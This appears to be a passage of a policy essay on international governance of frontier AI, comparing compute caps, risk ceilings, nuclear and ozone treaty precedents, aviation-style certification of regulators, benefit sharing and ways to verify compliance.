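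Developing countries might find the enforcement of a cap harder to accept than the cap itself. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, combines thresholds on training computation with hardware consolidation, restrictions on research, and international verification. In the near term, it recommends tracking AI hardware and keeping the chip supply chain concentrated. India, the Gulf states and China are trying to reduce that concentration, or at least their dependence on it. Having few suppliers makes cheating easier to catch, but it also makes buyers easier to cut off. Suppliers could offer a binding guarantee of chips to countries that comply, but none has done so.

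The level of the cap raises a similar conflict, because better algorithms are a reason to lower it over time, while the access claim is a reason to raise it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gave 10^24 operations as an example of a licensing threshold for developers. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 chips reach that figure in 29 days, so a threshold at that level would now include fairly modest national programmes.

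An international body that licenses developers or inspects their laboratories conflicts most directly with the American position and is also in tension with the control claim, which many other governments make. Yet it could satisfy the participation claim better than the other forms, because members would have votes on its board. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) lists the functions that scholars have proposed for such institutions, including setting standards, monitoring compliance, detecting unauthorised development and certifying national regulators. Governments could adopt only some of these, and an organisation that certified regulators but left every licence to national officials would be much easier to join.

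Some scholars go further and propose that states carry out certain kinds of advanced AI development in a single joint project focused on safety. Every member would share in the results, and the world would run the risk once instead of many times. But the United States would have to give up its lead, and the present administration seems unlikely to accept that, however the plan is changed.

### Equal rights under a fixed ceiling

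The fifth form, a numerical ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, makes the claims conflict with each other. The following arithmetic uses invented risk levels to illustrate this.

Suppose each of N states claims an equal right to run a 0.1% yearly risk of causing a global catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^N. That is about 0.2% for 2 states, 1% for 10 states and 4.9% for 50. If all 193 UN members did so, the chance would be about 18% a year. The total risk grows with each state that uses the right, even if every state stays within its 0.1% limit.

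If governments fix the global total at 0.1%, an equal split among ten states gives each about 0.01%, a tenth of what it had claimed. The states therefore have to agree on the shares.

| Way of dividing a 0.1% ceiling | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| By present computing power | about 0.075% | about 0.015% | part of the remaining 0.01% |
| By population | about 0.004% | about 0.017% | about 0.018% |
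| Equally among 193 UN members | about 0.0005% | about 0.0005% | about 0.0005% |

The computing row uses the Scientific Panel's figures for the largest AI supercomputers. Dividing shares by population instead of computing power would cut the American share by nearly 95%. Washington could defend the computing row by arguing that its companies have already built the industry, and New Delhi could defend the population row by arguing that a person in Bihar has as much right to the benefits as a person in Ohio. Sovereign equality does not settle which basis to use, because it concerns states' legal standing and not their shares.

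The same difficulty applies to China's phrase "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules." If governments apply one unchanging rule to every developer, the total risk rises as more states join in. If they hold the total fixed, they have to tighten the rule each time a new state joins, and others will blame the newcomer.

If nine of the ten states kept to 0.01% and the tenth ran a 0.1% risk, the total would be about 0.19%, nearly double the ceiling but still about a fifth of the 1% that the ten would run without any agreement. One refusal would therefore breach the ceiling, but the other states' restraint would still be worthwhile unless the refusal led them to start racing again.

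The formula assumes that states' risks are independent, which is doubtful. Laboratories use similar methods, so one flaw could appear in several at once, which would make the total risk lower than the formula gives. Rivalry, however, could push each state's risk above what it would run alone. Since nobody can measure a country's share to within a factor of ten, or perhaps a hundred, it would be more sensible to use a ceiling as a target for setting uniform rules than to divide it among states.

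States would have no shares to fight over if the permitted amount were zero, as it is under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A total ban might suit a narrow class of systems, such as models built to copy themselves without permission. Few governments would accept a ban on all frontier AI, because they want to use it in medicine, industry and defence.

### Peaceful use and the enrichment disputes

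States have tried before to combine a right with a limit. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy but ties it to Articles I and II, which forbid the spread of nuclear weapons (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the treaty's inspections, known as safeguards.

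Article IV does not mention enrichment. Most power reactors need uranium with 3% to 5% of the isotope U-235, weapons usually need about 90%, and the same centrifuges can produce both grades. The early stages take most of the effort, so a country that has enriched uranium to 20% has done about nine-tenths of the work towards weapons-grade material. A state can therefore get close to a bomb while describing everything it does as peaceful.

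Iran did much of its early enrichment work in secret. After outsiders revealed a plant at Natanz in 2002, it defended enrichment as its right under Article IV. In 2006 the Security Council ordered it to stop. In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted a 3.67% limit on enrichment and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021, and in June 2025 the United States bombed its enrichment sites.

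The two sides still read Article IV of the NPT differently. An American statement to a treaty conference, reproduced in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, called "spurious" some states' claims that others were wrongfully trying to halt legitimate nuclear programmes. Iran Daily's *International agreements as ...* complains that peaceful programmes in non-nuclear states have met with suspicion for decades, although the right to them is explicit. Iran Daily is a state newspaper, but governments with no sympathy for Tehran have also objected to others deciding which peaceful technology they may own. Japan enriches uranium under safeguards with little objection, which suggests that trust in the government has mattered more than the treaty's wording.

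A treaty that recognised an inalienable right to peaceful AI would probably produce the same dispute. One large training run can produce a model useful for both medical work and hacking, so a state could claim a peaceful purpose for almost any run. Drafters would do better to restrict a measurable activity, such as training runs above a certain size, than to protect or forbid a purpose. They would also need to state whether the right covers training a frontier model or only using one.

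Nuclear diplomats have also tried to make enrichment unnecessary. In a 2009 agreement, the UAE gave up enrichment in return for nuclear cooperation with the United States, and it can ask for new terms if another country in the Middle East gets better ones. Saudi Arabia long resisted doing the same. In 2019 the IAEA filled a fuel bank in Kazakhstan with 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, so that a country whose supplier cut it off for political reasons could still fuel a reactor. An AI equivalent would be a reserve of computing power, or a guaranteed licence for strong models, that no single government could withdraw. It would satisfy the access claim more fully than the control claim, since the user would still depend on somebody else's machines.

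### Later deadlines and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a better precedent for bringing in countries that fear losing out. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year got ten extra years to comply. The protocol eventually required rich countries to stop producing and using chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying gases, by 1996 and developing countries to stop by 2010.

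The delay was not enough for India and China, which stayed out at first. They joined after the parties agreed to create the Protocol's fund for developing countries. Seven developing and seven richer countries sit on the fund's executive committee, and if they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority within each group. This arrangement satisfied the participation claim because neither group could outvote the other. The fund has since paid out more than $4 billion.

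The parties to the Protocol also agreed to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside it. Trager and colleagues note that American companies are believed to have supported the Protocol partly because they wanted their foreign competitors to face the same rules. American AI companies might support a global limit for the same reason if they expected Washington to regulate them anyway.

The Protocol is also relevant to the American worry about bodies that tighten their own rules. If consensus fails, its parties can speed up the reductions for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the new schedule binds every party without further ratification. The US Senate still consented to the Protocol in 1988 with no votes against. But the Senate was considering a narrow subject with good scientific evidence, and it would have neither with frontier AI.

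The grace period would be dangerous if governments copied it directly. Letting developing countries use the old gases in refrigerators for a few extra years did limited harm, but a ten-year exemption from a cap on training runs would encourage companies to build their largest data centres in the exempt countries. It would be safer to apply the cap everywhere from the first day and allow delays for duties such as setting up a regulator. Most developing countries would lose little, since they have no runs near a frontier cap.

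The ozone treaty also had the advantage that chemical companies could develop substitutes for the chemicals it restricted. No substitute yet offers the benefits of frontier AI without its risks, so money alone would make up for less of what a state gave up under an AI treaty.

### Certifying regulators

Aviation shows how states can have common rules without a global regulator. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an aircraft. National regulators handle enforcement. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards. China recognises foreign crew licences only if the standards behind them at least match ICAO's.

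Trager and colleagues propose a similar International AI Organization for civilian systems. It would certify countries rather than companies. National regulators would license large models, the firms that train them and large data centres, and the organisation would check that the regulators did this properly. Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting chips to those countries.

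Much of this plan fits the claims well. Kratsios told the Council that each people's own representatives should regulate for them, and under the plan they would. Trager and colleagues argue that the plan would preserve national sovereignty because each government could choose how to implement the standards. Laboratories would deal with their own country's officials, which would ease the fear that foreign inspectors would steal secrets. A small state such as Barbados could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf instead of building its own agency.

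The plan is weaker against the holdouts that matter most. If Argentina refused certification, other countries could do without its AI services. If the United States refused, enforcing the trade restrictions would mean giving up American models and much of the software built on them, and most countries would probably choose not to. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that members restrict trade with outsiders by default and need a political effort to stop. They concede that the departure of one key market could set off a cascade that weakens the whole arrangement.

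Developing countries might also see the chip restrictions as the "technology denial" that India complains of, but they would have helped to write the criteria and could find out how to meet them. That depends on who sits on the board, and Trager and colleagues want places for both frontier and non-frontier states. Another of their models, the Financial Action Task Force, shows the danger of leaving states out. It has about 40 members but grades the money-laundering controls of most of the world. The UAE, which is not a member in its own right, spent almost two years on its "grey list" of countries with weak controls, until February 2024.

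National regulators can also become too close to their own companies. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, investigators found that the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and it could act first because several regulators had authority over the same aircraft. A model in training inside one country has only one regulator, so a similar system for AI would need another way for outsiders to raise an alarm before release.

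### Benefits in exchange for restraint

Recent work suggests that frontier states could trade access for restraint. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes a possible "Grand Bargain" in which countries get a share of AI's benefits if they accept safety standards. Frontier states could also promise benefits to rivals who might otherwise take risks to catch up, since a state that expects a reliable share of the gains has less reason to take those risks.

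The benefits could be resources for building AI, access to finished models, or money. Resources such as chips, training data and technical staff would best satisfy the access and control claims, but they would create new developers whom the treaty would have to supervise. Access to finished models over the internet is safer because the provider can watch for misuse, but the provider can also cut it off. Money adds the least risk but would do the least for a government like India's, which wants its own models.

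Dennis and colleagues discuss several objections to the idea. Markets may spread the benefits without help, which would make the offer worth little. Leading states may refuse to share things they regard as strategic. They may also break their promises after other countries have come to rely on them, or use the benefits to extract unrelated concessions. Under some models of competition, sharing technology makes a race worse because it gives a chance to a state that was too far behind to compete.

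The nuclear bargain gives some support to the last worry. Under "Atoms for Peace", which President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953, the United States and its partners spread civilian nuclear technology, hoping to discourage weapons programs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Supplying model weights would be even riskier, because the supplier could never get them back.

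The UN has the beginnings of a mechanism for sharing. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a global network for building AI capacity in Geneva in July 2026. Governments could connect the fund to a limit, as the ozone negotiators did with theirs, but the countries with frontier laboratories would have to pay for much of it. Countries without such laboratories also have some bargaining power if they act together. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that shared safety baselines could strengthen the collective position of countries now choosing between closed American systems and open Chinese ones.

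### Checking compliance without giving away secrets

Every such bargain depends on states being able to see whether the others are keeping it. Baker and colleagues say inspectors must check that the large AI jobs a state declares are what it claims, and look for jobs and data centres it has not declared. They consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, which would exclude universities and small companies.

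One proposal has six largely independent layers of checking. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. Devices attached to the cables could read the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure electricity use. The other three rely on people, through protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

The sensors would help inspectors check whether an operator has declared all its computing. Suppose a data centre can perform 10 × 10^25 operations in three months and its operator declares jobs that add up to 6 × 10^25. If the power readings show that the chips were busy the whole time, 4 × 10^25 operations are undeclared, enough to train a model well above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Inspectors could ask for an explanation without seeing the model's weights.

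This kind of checking could also help with the access claim. Baker and colleagues argue that exporters who could verify how buyers use their chips would not need to ban sales to whole countries. A hospital network in Pakistan could then buy chips that today require a licence because of worries about military use. In exchange, the buyer would give up some control by accepting monitoring on its own territory.

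Most of the technical layers do not yet exist in a form that would withstand a determined state. The RAND researchers leading the work expect that states could get around the chip features and attached devices without substantial further progress, and their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but they work much less well where the state can jail whistleblowers.

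*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that physical inspections of data centres could often substitute for the missing technology. Inspectors can already count chips and compare the numbers with purchase records. But Washington refused such inspections of biological laboratories in 2001, and Beijing would be unlikely to welcome them in data centres either. A similar problem arose in 2004, when Brazil covered the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design. The IAEA eventually agreed to inspect the pipes and connections around them, which gave it enough information about the uranium.

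Governments could start with steps short of inspections. *The Closing Window* recommends that Washington and Beijing exchange the locations of their major AI data centres and updates on what their systems can do. They could do this through the incident channel they announced in September 2026. Each side could check many of the locations with satellite images, because large data centres are hard to hide, but would have to take the capability reports on trust until someone builds tools to test them.
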